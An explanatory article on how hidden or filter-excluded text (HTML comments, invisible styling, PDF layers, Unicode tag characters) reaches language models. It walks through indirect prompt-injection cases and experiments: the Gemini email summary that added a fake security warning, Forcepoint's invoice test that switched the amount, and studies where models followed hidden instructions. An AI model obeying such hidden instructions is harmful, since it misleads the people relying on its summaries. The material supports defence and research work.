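# How language models act on text that traditional security filters exclude

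## What security filters skip, and why skipping it was safe

A security filter is a program that inspects a file or message before anyone runs or reads it, and flags or blocks what looks harmful. Older, rule-based filters parse the content and apply fixed rules to the result. Static code analysers, virus scanners that search for known byte patterns, and keyword spam filters work this way. They skip text that the program they protect will never run, or that the person they protect will never see, such as comments in source code, web page elements that a browser does not display, and characters that have no visible shape. Text that a rule-based filter skips for this reason is excluded text. It is also hidden text if a person looking at the normal display cannot see it.

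A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. People use language models to summarise web pages, review code, answer mail and screen software for malware. A security tool whose verdict comes from a language model is called a model-based filter. Language models often receive the raw source, which is the file or message as stored, before any program has rendered, stripped or run it. The raw source can include text that traditional filters exclude, and the model can interpret that text. It may follow an instruction in a comment, accept a false statement there as true, or stop the task early. It may also do none of these things, and much of the research on the subject measures how often each one happens.

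### What filters and reviewers leave out

Static analysis checks code by parsing it, without running it. CodeQL, the analysis engine behind code scanning on the software-hosting site GitHub, turns source code into a database and runs queries over it. Analysis tools often reduce the code to an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of the program's structure. According to GitHub's *Code scanning and Ruby* (2022), that tree leaves out comments, whitespace and parentheses because they do not affect what the program means. The Ruby version of CodeQL keeps the full parse in its database because such details are sometimes useful, but most of its queries use the reduced tree. The analyser also has information that no single line of the file states. For compiled languages, this includes types and name binding, the link between a name and the definition it refers to, according to GitHub's documentation.

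Skipping comments helps Flawfinder, a simple analyser for C and C++, avoid false warnings. It splits the code into words and symbols, discards the comments, and looks for the names of functions that often cause security flaws. One is `strcpy`, which copies text without checking whether the destination has room for it. A programmer who writes "replaced strcpy here" in a comment has removed a danger, so a warning about that line would waste someone's time. According to its manual, Flawfinder already produces many false positives, and matching words in comments would add more without finding any more flaws.

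Signature scanners skip comments to catch more malicious files. ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner, compares files with a database of signatures, including byte patterns and hashes, which are numerical fingerprints of whole files. A hash stops matching if one byte of the file changes, so an attacker could evade it by putting a different comment in each copy of a malicious web page. Before ClamAV looks for patterns in HTML, it converts the page to lower case and removes comments and extra white space, which makes the copies identical again. It cleans up plain text files in a similar way.

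ClamAV also skips files that exceed its default size limits. Unlike a comment, which is inert, an oversized file may contain a working virus. Whoever sets the limit accepts an occasional false negative, a harmful item that the filter fails to flag, in return for speed.

The spam filter SpamAssassin has "body" rules that are meant to match what the recipient will read. Before applying them, the software decodes the message, converts the HTML to text and reduces every run of white space to a single space. If a sender puts an empty pair of formatting tags in the middle of the word "lottery", the recipient still sees the whole word and the rule can still match it. Rule writers who want the markup can use a "rawbody" rule, which leaves HTML tags and line breaks in place, according to the manual text in SpamAssassin's *Bug 6091*.

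A person who checks a web page in a browser unintentionally skips some of its text. The browser doesn't show HTML comments or elements hidden by the page's styling, and people don't notice white letters on a white background. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) lists these among the ways to conceal text from people. For most purposes, skipping this text used to be harmless because a page affects its visitors through what they see. Moderators would also review far fewer pages if they read the source of each one.

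### The safety condition

It is possible to state exactly when such an omission is safe. Let I be the protected program (I for interpreter, a program that runs code), and split a document into active text e, which the filter inspects, and excluded text h, which it skips. Write I(e, h) for everything the program does with the document: the output it produces, the files it changes, the connections it opens. Excluding h is safe if

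I(e, h) = I(e, h′) for every h and h′.

In words, replacing the excluded text with any other excluded text would not change the program's behaviour. Setting h′ to the empty text shows that this behaviour depends on e alone. If a document is harmful only because of what the program does with it, then its harmfulness also depends on e alone. A perfect filter could therefore reach the same verdict from e as from the whole file. The same reasoning applies to a person viewing a rendered page, with I standing for how that person responds to the document.

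The condition's guarantee is limited. It concerns the information a filter has, and a filter can still use that information badly. Flawfinder, for example, does not track the flow of data through a program, and it misses many flaws in e. The condition also holds only for the reader named in it. A password in a comment does not affect the compiled program, but it is very useful to an intruder who opens the file. Finally, the boundary between e and h has to be the program's own. In Go, certain comments determine which operating systems the compiler includes a file for, so a filter that skipped everything that looks like a comment would skip some active text.

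Ideally, the filter also meets the condition, so that nothing in h can change its output. Flawfinder falls short of this in two small ways. First, programmers who have checked a line and found it harmless can add the comment "Flawfinder: ignore" to suppress warnings for that line. An attacker who writes the code could do the same, so there is good reason to use the option that makes Flawfinder disregard these comments. Second, under Python 3, Flawfinder stops with an error if a file contains bytes that are invalid in the expected character encoding, even if those bytes are in a comment.

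So excluded text could affect a rule-based filter even before language models, but an administrator can know these cases in advance and handle them. Only a handful of fixed phrases suppress a warning, and a comment that makes the same request in other words has no effect.

### Why a language model does not meet the condition

A compiler starts by separating code from comments, but a language model has no such step. Software splits the file into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and places them in the model's context, the single sequence of instructions and data that the model reads before it answers. When a developer asks for a review of a source file, the context contains the product builder's standing instructions, the developer's request, and the file with its comments. The model calculates a likely next token from the whole sequence, adds it to the end, and repeats this until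 the answer is complete. Tokens from comments enter that calculation in the same way as tokens from code.

For some documents, changing h to h′ while keeping e the same changes the output of a model M, so M(e, h) ≠ M(e, h′). Models often choose among likely tokens at random, so M(e, h) is best understood as the set of possible answers with their probabilities. A filter that inspects only e can assess e correctly and still pass a file in which h changes what the model does.

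However, the inequality holds if just one pair of comments leads to different answers. It doesn't show how often an attacker can find such a pair or how much harm the different answer does. The dependence on h can also be desirable. A developer who asks what a function is for wants the model to consider the comments, since they may be the best evidence available.

The best-known way to exploit this dependence is prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies text that the model treats as instructions. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the product. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the instructions in content, such as a web page, an email or a code file, that a model later reads during someone else's task. This is the form that can use excluded text, because the victim gives the model the document without having seen everything in it.

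McHugh, whose company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, attributes it to systems that join trusted instructions and untrusted input and then fail to keep them apart. Early researchers compared this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never parses the data as a command. McHugh reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that the comparison is dangerous for defenders who expect a similar fix for language models. Current models don't inherently distinguish data from instructions, and some risk may always remain. The centre prefers to think of the model as a confusable deputy, a program with legitimate permissions that an outsider can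 steer into misusing them.

Permissions matter most with agents, which are language models that can take actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending mail. In a chatbot, h can cause a wrong answer, but in an agent it can cause the user to lose a file or leak a key. McHugh points out that such an attack doesn't have to overcome the model's safety training, because the agent is using access it already has.

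### One file, four readers

The following function in C greets a user by name.

```c
/* Every caller checks that name has at most 15 characters. */
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

Suppose the comment is false and no caller checks anything. The function sets aside 16 bytes and copies the name into them. C ends every string with a one-byte marker, so a name of 16 or more characters overwrites neighbouring memory, which is a classic security flaw.

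A view is the part of a document that one reader (a person, program, filter or model) receives. Four readers of this file have the following views.

| Reader | View | What a different comment could change |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The code without the comment | Nothing |
| Static analyser (Flawfinder) | Function names and their arguments | Nothing, apart from a comment in the fixed "ignore" format |
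| Human reviewer | The whole file, in an editor | The reviewer's opinion of the code |
| Language model | The whole file as tokens, along with the instructions for the task | The model's answer |

The compiler produces the same program whether the comment is true, false or missing, and Flawfinder reports the call to `strcpy` in each case. Comments have always been able to mislead human reviewers, and a reviewer in a hurry may accept this one. A careful reviewer will treat it as a claim and search the rest of the program for the callers to check it.

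A model that has only this file in its context cannot check the callers. It may report the flaw anyway, since unchecked uses of `strcpy` are a well-known example of it. It may also reason that the length check happens elsewhere and pass the function as safe. With a comment that no caller checks the length, the model would probably be more likely to report the flaw, even though the code would be the same.

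If a false statement is in an HTML comment on a web page, the browser doesn't display it, so a visitor has no chance to doubt it. A model that reads the page's raw source still receives the statement.

### Seen and unseen

Any piece of text in a program file is seen by the model, the interpreter, both, or neither. Clive Robinson, a reader of Bruce Schneier's security blog, set out these combinations in a comment on Schneier's post *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), which is about malware that opens with a long code comment aimed at AI scanners.

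| | Interpreter sees it | Interpreter does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model sees it** | Ordinary code | A comment in a file that the model receives whole |
| **Model does not see it** | Code beyond the point where the software cut off a long file | A comment beyond that point |

Designers of rule-based filters had to worry only about the left-hand column, because only text in that column could affect the protected machine. An attacker who wants to influence a model without disturbing the program uses the top right-hand cell, as the malware in Schneier's post did. In June, the software security company JFrog (2026) also found malicious Python packages containing prompt injection directed at AI coding assistants. The bottom left-hand cell poses a different danger when the model is the filter, because harmful code there runs without the model having examined it.

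Robinson also recognized that two columns are too few. The interpreter and the model both read a variable's name, but the interpreter uses it only as a label, and any other label would do. The model reads the name as ordinary text, and thus as evidence of what the variable contains. If a programmer renames `buf` to `checked_name` throughout the function above, the program behaves as before, but the model's answer may change. Robinson's other example is text in a part of the program that the interpreter could reach in principle but never runs. The text that can affect M without affecting I therefore includes more than the comments and hidden elements that a filter deletes. Some of it is wording inside e, which no filter can delete without breaking the program.

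### Intrusion detectors in 1998

Filters that read data differently from the machines they protect are an old problem. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) studied network intrusion detectors, which copy the traffic on a network and search it for signs of attack. Data crosses a network in small packets, which the detector and the destination computer must each reassemble to recover the message. Most detectors of the time searched the reassembled message for strings that suggested an attack, such as "phf", the name of a web server program that attackers were known to target.

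In an insertion attack, the attacker adds packets that the detector accepts and the destination rejects. The destination assembles a request that contains "phf", but the detector's copy has padding between the letters, so its search fails. The attacker can do this using the packet's time-to-live field, a counter that each router reduces by one until the packet expires. The attacker sets the counter high enough for the packet to reach the detector but too low for it to reach a destination further on.

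In an evasion attack, the reverse of insertion, the detector rejects a packet that the destination accepts, so the detector's version of the request is missing a part. The obvious repair for insertion is to make the detector stricter about the packets it accepts, but this is risky because it makes the detector easier to evade.

Some of these faults were bugs, such as a failure to verify a checksum, and the manufacturers could fix them. Others could not be fixed within the detector. When two fragments of a packet overlapped and contained different data, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while Linux kept the newer in certain arrangements. A detector could not tell from the packets alone which version the destination would keep. Ptacek and Newsham called a case ambiguous if an important conclusion about a packet required a second source of information, such as knowledge of the destination's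 operating system. They tested four of the most popular detectors and found all of them vulnerable to every class of attack. The detectors also failed open, because they only listened to the traffic and an attacker who crashed one could carry on unmonitored.

In the notation used above, the detector had the wrong e. The safety condition may have held for the destination computer, which did ignore the packets it rejected, but the detector drew the line between active and excluded data in a different place. The detector needed better information about one machine, whose behaviour was fixed. A filter can also check directly whether two views disagree. Many emails contain the same message in both HTML and plain text, and a rule in SpamAssassin's *20 body tests* checks whether the two differ, which requires no understanding of either version.

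A filter can skip exactly the text that the protected program ignores and still miss an attack, because a language model may also read that text. The filter can easily read comments too, but predicting what each comment will do to the model is hard. In 1998, the padding between the letters of "phf" needed no meaning because it only had to break up the string. A language model responds to what the text means, and the same meaning can be worded in any number of ways. McHugh argues that string matching fails for this reason, since two attacks can have the same purpose without sharing a word, though he supports the point with examples rather than measurements. Flawfinder's "ignore" comment is different because all the phrases that work can be listed on one line.

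## How skipped text reaches a language model and changes its output

Excluded text can influence a language model only if the model receives it. Ordinary software converts a document several times between the web server or mailbox and the model. Some conversions delete hidden text, while others keep it but delete the evidence that it was hidden from people.

### From a web page to the context

Here is the source of a web page for an imaginary bakery, slightly shortened.

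```html
<head>
  <title>Hill Street Bakery</title>
  <meta name="description" content="Bread baked daily">
</head>
<body>
  <!-- Prices last checked in March -->
  <img src="loaf.jpg" alt="A sourdough loaf">
  <p>A loaf costs £4.</p>
  <p style="display:none">A loaf costs £5.</p>
  <p style="font-size:0">We close on Mondays.</p>
</body>
```

A visitor sees a picture of a loaf and a price of £4. The owner has also typed in next year's price, £5, and hidden it until January. A designer accidentally shrank the line about Mondays to zero size. Neither line is an attack. Suppose a customer asks an AI assistant what a loaf costs.

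The assistant's software first fetches the page. The server returns HTML and headers, which are lines of technical information that browsers never display. A simple program reads only this response, but one that controls a real browser also runs the page's scripts, which can add text that was not in the HTML. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam advertisement with a script that decoded hidden instructions and placed them off-screen after a delay, so that early scans would miss them. The original HTML contained these instructions only as an encoded string.

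Next, a parser turns the HTML into a tree in which each paragraph, image and comment is a separate node. The tree still contains all the hidden text and the style attributes that hide it.

Most of the losses happen when the software extracts text from the tree. BeautifulSoup, a popular Python library, omits comments and attributes by default, so the note about March, the page description and the label on the picture disappear. But BeautifulSoup doesn't work out what a browser would display, and it returns this:

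```
Hill Street Bakery
A loaf costs £4.
A loaf costs £5.
We close on Mondays.
```

A program that controls a browser can read the rendered text instead. It will miss the £5 price, because `display:none` removes an element from the page layout, but it will usually still get the sentence about Mondays, because the browser lays out letters of size zero.

Many pipelines then normalise the text, for example by merging repeated spaces and deleting duplicates. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of web agents, describes fixed rules that delete a piece of text if the surrounding element's label already contains the same words. Before comparing the two, the rules strip a block of characters that websites use for icons and that usually look blank. The rules are meant to save tokens, and any security benefit is accidental. Text in other invisible Unicode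 characters can pass through a step like this.

Finally, a tokeniser turns the text into tokens, and the software joins them to the developer's instructions and the customer's question in one context. A developer can put markers around the page's text to set it apart from the instructions, but the markers are tokens too, and the model may not give them the weight the developer intended.

The model now has two prices for a loaf and may give the right one, the wrong one or both. Text that no visitor can see has changed the likely answers, even without an attacker.

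### Four views of the same page

Developers choose among several kinds of input for a model, and each lets through different hidden text.

The raw source contains almost everything, including the clues that some text is hidden. It is also long, so agents often read it when the files are short, such as the Markdown files programmers use for documentation. Most AI agents on GitHub receive raw Markdown, according to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), so a project's maintainer and the maintainer's agent can see different versions of the same message. *When Skills Lie* (2026) describes the same difference in "skills", files of recommended procedures for agents. An HTML comment in a skill does not appear on the formatted page that a user reviews, but the agent reads it as part of its instructions.

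Extracted text is much shorter than the page's HTML. Some extractors keep all the text in the page, and others try to find the main article and drop menus, footers and advertisements.

An accessibility tree is a structured description of a web page, which browsers build for screen readers. Each node has a role, such as "button" or "heading", and a name. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a form field for a parcel's weight that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few in the tree. It also notes that many websites are badly labelled, so the tree may leave out controls that the agent needs. Trees differ between platforms, and on smartphones the equivalent description of an app's screen includes hidden and off-screen elements, according to *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026).

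A screenshot is the closest to what a person sees. The model receives an image and has to read any words in it.

The table shows which hidden text usually survives in each view. The answers describe common behaviour, and particular tools differ.

| Hidden text | Raw source | Extracted text | Accessibility tree (browser) | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comments | Yes | Usually no | No | No |
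| Elements hidden with `display:none` or `visibility:hidden` | Yes | Yes, unless the extractor checks styles | Usually no | No |
| Zero-size, transparent or background-coloured text | Yes | Yes | Usually yes | No, though software may read very faint text |
| Metadata | Yes, but response headers only if the software keeps them | Often just the title | Often just the title | No |
| `alt` and `aria-label` attributes | Yes | Usually no | Yes | No |
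| PDF text drawn in invisible mode | Yes, usually compressed | Yes | Depends on the PDF viewer | No |

The `alt` and `aria-label` attributes in the fifth row are hidden from most visitors because they hold descriptions for people who use screen readers. Deleting them would make some pages harder for an agent to use.

The last row refers to text rendering mode 3, a PDF feature that draws letters with neither a fill nor an outline. Scanned documents commonly use it to lay an invisible copy of the words over the picture of the page so that readers can search and copy the text. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, lists other ways to hide text in a PDF, including switched-off layers and text outside the page's boundaries, and notes that tools handle them differently. The common extraction program pdftotext ignores switched-off layers and text beyond the outermost boundary, but Murray reports that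 ChatGPT could read both. A company that scans PDFs with pdftotext before giving them to such an assistant would have the same problem as the intrusion detectors of 1998, which rebuilt a different message from the one the destination received.

Screenshots can also contain text that software can read but people can't see. While building a detector for hidden prompts, Murray found that Tesseract, a program that reads text in images, could recognise letters in the colour #fefefe on a background of #ffffff, although both colours look white to a person.

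A screenshot keeps hidden text from a model only if it replaces the other views of the page. Many agents also receive an accessibility tree, and its text stays in the context. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a calendar website. Injections succeeded in 9 of 104 runs when the model received only the tree and in 11 of 105 when it also received a screenshot. The difference could easily be due to chance, although a test of this size could miss a moderate effect.

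### Why hidden text looks ordinary to the model

A browser uses the style rules, the window size, the colours of neighbouring elements and the order in which they overlap to work out whether text is visible. Once an extractor has discarded everything except the words, the hidden sentence "A loaf costs £5." has the same form as the visible sentence above it, so its tokens contain no sign that it was hidden.

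This can be put exactly. Let T stand for all the software steps before the model, and let d₁ and d₂ be two documents that differ only in that one passage is visible in d₁ and hidden in d₂. If

T(d₁) = T(d₂),

the model receives identical tokens in both cases, and its possible answers have identical probabilities. No amount of training could enable a model to tell the two documents apart from this input.

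*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) points out that converting a PDF to plain text can discard coordinates, rendering modes, fonts and annotations. A safety check that runs after the conversion can judge a passage only by its wording, though the suspicious thing about it may have been its position far outside the page.

A model that reads raw HTML has a better chance of recognising hidden text. In the bakery page, `display:none` is right next to the £5 price, so a model that has learned about web design can infer that the price is hidden. But designers often keep style rules in a separate file and refer to them by a short name. The model then sees a paragraph labelled `class="p2"`, for instance, and cannot tell that the other file hides it. White text is invisible only against a white background, and the rule for the background may be hundreds of lines away.

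Developers can also add the missing information by labeling which elements are visible. In the page descriptions printed in *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, software has added the word "visible" to elements in both the HTML and the accessibility tree. The label is useful but imperfect, at least as printed, because the links "RecentChanges" and "Preferences" appear in the screenshot but lack the label in the tree.

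Some current assistants apparently compare views of a document without being asked. For *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) made two PDF versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page. The text layer of one PDF also contained an invisible sixth problem and requests that an AI solver identify itself, deal with a cryptographic signature and repeat a phrase from *The Shining*. Howard gave each version to Claude and to OpenAI's Codex in a new session and asked for a worked answer sheet.

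Both assistants solved the sixth problem, and both noted that it was not part of the visible quiz. They did not sign anything, state their identity or repeat the phrase. Codex added that it treated notes aimed at AI as content, not instructions. The hidden problem therefore added to the assistants' work even though they recognised the text as hidden and rejected its orders. Howard made only one run per assistant and version, and did not control how either one processed the PDF, so the answer sheets show that this behaviour can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

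### A test of four representations

A model might follow fewer hidden instructions when its input preserves clues that they were hidden. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, using real injections collected from public websites. They chose 100 distinct injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers then read each answer to check whether the model had followed the injection instead of summarising the page.

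| Form of the page | Runs in which the model followed the injection | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text from BeautifulSoup | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the higher rate for plain text to the loss of structure, which makes the injected words look like ordinary page content. They also warn against reading the low rates for HTML and raw responses as resistance, since many of those runs failed because the page was too long for the model. These failures do not explain the whole gap, since excluding them raises the rate for HTML only from 1.1% to about 1.4%.

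The experiment cannot rule out another explanation, which is that in some runs the model may have ignored an injection because it never received it. The snapshot is a kind of accessibility tree produced by Playwright, a program for controlling browsers, and would normally omit comments, metadata and elements with `display:none`. The plain text has the same problem. Many of the injections in the wider collection were in headers, comments or metadata, which BeautifulSoup leaves out by default. If a good part of the 100 were in those places too, then 3.9% is an underestimate of how often models follow an injection that reaches them as plain text. A cleaner test would first record which injections were present in each form of the page.

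Small models were the most easily misled, following 8.0% of the injections in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The closed-source models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, pointed out the injection in a quarter of all runs. But in six runs across the whole experiment, a model recognised the injection and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

### Eight hiding places in HTML

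An earlier experiment found much higher rates. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, built about 280 web pages, half of them clean and half with an injected instruction. The pages imitated blogs, product listings, privacy policies and similar material. Each injected page used one of eight hiding places, chosen at random:

- an element with `display:none`
- an HTML comment
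- a hidden script element
- an attribute in base64, a common way to encode data as letters and digits
- an `aria-label` attribute
- a description in the page's metadata
- a fully transparent element
- the `alt` text of an image.

A program opened each page in a browser and saved its full HTML and visible text. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B IT received both and had to write a one-paragraph summary.

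Verma and Yadav read the summaries and counted an injection as successful if the summary had changed in the way the injected instruction specified. This happened for 41 of 140 injected pages with Llama 4 Scout (29.3%) and for 22 of 140 with Gemma (15.7%). In one example, the metadata of a page of customer reviews contained a request for a summary in the style of a pirate, and the model produced one.

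The researchers also calculated two scores for the similarity between the summaries of the clean and injected versions of each page. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both summaries in the same order, even if other words come in between. If that sequence has L words and the summaries have m and n words, it covers L/m of one summary and L/n of the other, and the F1 score combines these shares as 2L/(m + n). For the other score, a small model called SBERT turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

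| | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B IT |
|---|---|---|
| Successful injections | 41 of 140 | 22 of 140 |
| Average ROUGE-L | 0.301 | 0.327 |
| Average SBERT similarity | 0.698 | 0.695 |

The similarity scores are hard to interpret. Llama followed nearly twice as many injections as Gemma, but the two models' average scores are almost the same. A model can also summarise an unchanged page in different words each time. Without scores comparing summaries of the same clean page, readers cannot tell how much of the difference came from the injections. The manual counts are better evidence, though the paper does not report that a second person checked them.

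All the successes came from four of the eight hiding places.

| Hiding place | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B IT |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata description | 17 | 6 |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 |
| Transparent element | 10 | 9 |
| Hidden script element | 2 | 0 |
| Other four | 0 | 0 |

If the pages were split evenly, each hiding place would have 17 or 18, so Llama may have followed nearly every instruction in the metadata. Oddly, instructions in transparent elements worked, but those in elements with `display:none` did not, possibly because browsers usually include transparent text when a program extracts the visible text, so the model would have received the instruction twice. That cannot explain the results for comments and metadata, which were only in the HTML.

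In the pirate example, the summary of the clean page described the reviews as nonsensical phrases full of business jargon, which suggests that the researchers used filler text. A clear instruction may stand out more on a page with nothing else to summarise. The paper also gives the size of the dataset as 282 pages in one place and 28 in another. Gemma 2 dates from June 2024 and Llama 4 Scout from April 2025, so both models are now old. The 29% and 16% are therefore evidence that instructions in comments and metadata could redirect a summary in 2025, but they are a poor guide to what models do at the end of 2026.

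### Gemini's email summaries

In July 2025, *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described the best-known case in a commercial product, an attack that an outside researcher had reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI. The attack targeted the Gmail button for summarising an email with Google's Gemini model. The researcher hid an instruction in an email by writing it in white text of size zero. Gemini followed the instruction and added a false security warning to the end of the summary, with a phone number for the victim to call.

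The email needed no links or attachments, which many spam filters look for. The warning also seemed to come from Google, so it looked more trustworthy than the email itself. According to Figueroa, the attack worked because Gemini received the raw HTML and because the instruction was made to look like a message from an administrator. Gemini's inner workings are not public, so this is an outsider's explanation, and the disclosure does not include the number of failed attempts.

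Google had already announced defences in June. Its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes models that look for malicious instructions in emails and files, reminders to Gemini to stick to the user's task, removal of suspicious links, confirmation requests before risky actions, and notices to users when a defence stops something. Google was still introducing the detection models at the time. Removing links would not have helped against a warning that contained only a phone number.

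According to Tom's Guide, when journalists asked about the attack in July, Google referred them to this announcement. It said it was still introducing some of the defences and had no evidence of anyone using the technique against real victims. Such evidence now exists for email in general. In October 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found real phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants.

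By April 2026, Google was routinely updating its defences against indirect prompt injection. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the company collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, reproduces each one and generates variants. It uses the variants to retrain its detectors and Gemini, and simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with and without each new defence. Gavish writes that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", but reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often. Gavish gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often a hidden instruction still changes a summary in Gmail.

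### Forcepoint's invoice email

The security company Forcepoint published a more controlled test of the same idea in August 2026. For *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney built a summariser for Microsoft Outlook with as few protections as possible. An add-in reads the open email, and a script joins its headers and body into one string and sends it to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The model's standing instructions are two short sentences telling it to summarise the email. The add-in then displays the answer.

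Gibney wrote an email about an invoice and made a second version with an extra passage in white, size-zero text. The passage contained a different amount and date, presented as the correct ones, and an instruction to the model not to mention the passage. The recipient saw 537 characters, but the summariser sent the model 1,009, including the 472 in the hidden passage. The two emails looked the same in Outlook except for a slightly larger gap before the sign-off.

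Before starting, Gibney fixed four outcomes to check, and then ran each version ten times.

| The summary contains | Original email | Email with the hidden passage |
|---|---|---|
| The false amount, €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The false date and time, 3 September at 14:00 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The name of the real contact | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The real deadline, 21 August | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

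The false amount was more than five times the real one. None of the summaries mentioned a contradiction or a hidden notice, so someone who read only the summary had no reason to check the email.

How the email was sent mattered a little. Outlook's editor removes hiding styles from pasted text, so the only way to hide text there is to make it white on a white background. An email sent by a program kept these styles, and nothing removed them when the message arrived.

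The score of ten out of ten shows that the result for this email was stable, but not how many other emails would work. Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero. This makes the runs easy to reproduce, but it also makes them close to ten copies of one observation. Gibney expects similar results from other models in an equally unprotected system, but tested only this one.

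Gibney also points out that the hidden passage combined invisible text with an instruction, and that the test does not show whether either would work alone. The same is true of Verma and Yadav's pages and the Gemini attack. In each case, the comparison is between a document with a hidden instruction and one with nothing in its place.

### The same text, visible and hidden

To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs four versions of each document.

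| | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary statement** | A | B |
| **Instruction to the model** | C | D |

For the invoice, version A might contain an extra sentence with a different amount in normal letters, and version B the same sentence in letters of size zero. Versions C and D would contain the instruction to prefer that amount, visible in C and hidden in D. Comparing C with D would show how hiding an instruction changes its effect, and comparing B with D would show what the instruction adds to hidden text. Gibney tested only D and an email without any extra passage.

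Each pair must have the same words in the same position, and the experiment needs many different documents, since repeating one email at temperature zero adds little. CrackedPDFs is a good model for this part of the design, although its purpose is to test detectors. Thienpreecha and Subramanian made both the injected files and their harmless counterparts from the same 4,983 base documents. This precaution proved necessary, as further checks showed that one text-only detector had achieved a perfect score by relying on accidental features of the dataset.

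In *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Forcepoint made six test emails and presented their content in plain view, below 30 blank lines or with hidden styling. A forged message in an email thread could change the tested summariser's output even without hidden text or anything that read like a command.

If the software removes all styling before the model reads the email, then T(C) = T(D), so hiding the text cannot change how likely the model is to obey it, and no experiment is needed to compare C and D. Hiding can matter only when clues to it survive, as they do in raw HTML, in trees with visibility labels and in assistants that also view the page. In those cases it might even work against the attacker, because a capable model can treat hidden text as suspicious.

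Hiding text always makes a person less likely to notice it. Someone who sees the false amount in the email may wonder why there are two amounts and catch the error in the summary. A full experiment would also give people versions C and D, together with the model's summary, and count how many decide to pay €46,200.

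## Text written in invisible Unicode characters

The web pages and emails described so far use formatting to hide text written in ordinary letters from people. Plain text has no formatting, but a writer can still hide a message in it with characters that have no visible shape.

### Characters without a shape

Unicode assigns a number, called a code point, to each character in the world's writing systems. People write a code point as U+ followed by a hexadecimal number, such as U+0048 for the capital letter H. A text file stores only the numbers, and a font supplies the glyph, the shape that appears on the screen. Some code points have no glyph because they exist to tell software how to treat the characters next to them.

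*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) displayed 235 of Unicode's control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. It found 130 with no visible effect, but warns that some of these may show up in other software. For example, Language Log's 2024 blog post *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* links to a file with twelve invisible characters between two square brackets. The blogger saw only the brackets, but several readers saw accented letters and boxes because their browsers had guessed the wrong encoding.

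Four families of characters matter most here.

| Family | Legitimate use | Use in hiding text |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | Flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales | One tag stands for each letter |
| Zero-width characters | Persian and Arabic spelling, combined emoji | Two of them stand for 0 and 1 |
| Variation selectors | Choosing between versions of a symbol, such as a plain heart and a red emoji heart | 256 selectors, one for each possible value of a byte |
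| Bidirectional controls | Mixing Arabic or Hebrew with left-to-right text | They change the order in which text appears |

A filter that treats every invisible character as an attack would flag a lot of ordinary writing. Persian letters normally join within a word, but the verb *mi-khāham* ("I want") has a zero-width non-joiner after the prefix *mi*, which keeps the letters on either side unjoined without adding a space. Arabic writers sometimes use the opposite character, the zero-width joiner, to give a letter its joined shape when it stands alone, as in some abbreviations.

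Bidirectional controls can make a line of code appear in a different order from the one the compiler reads, so a reviewer can see all the letters and still misunderstand the line.

### The letter H

Tag characters occupy a block of Unicode from U+E0000 to U+E007F. The block mirrors ASCII, a set of 128 codes for English letters, digits and punctuation. The code point of each ASCII character's tag is the character's own code point plus E0000, so the tag for H (U+0048) is U+E0048. Unicode's designers created the tags to mark the language of a text, a use they now discourage. The emoji for the flag of England is a black flag followed by the tags for "gbeng" and a tag that ends the sequence.

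A keyword filter compares the stored characters with a list of words. In UTF-8, the usual way to store Unicode, H is the single byte 48, but its invisible tag character is the four bytes F3 A0 81 88, so a filter searching for a word in ordinary letters will not find the same word in tag characters. A rule that looks for tag characters is easy to write, but somebody has to think to add it.

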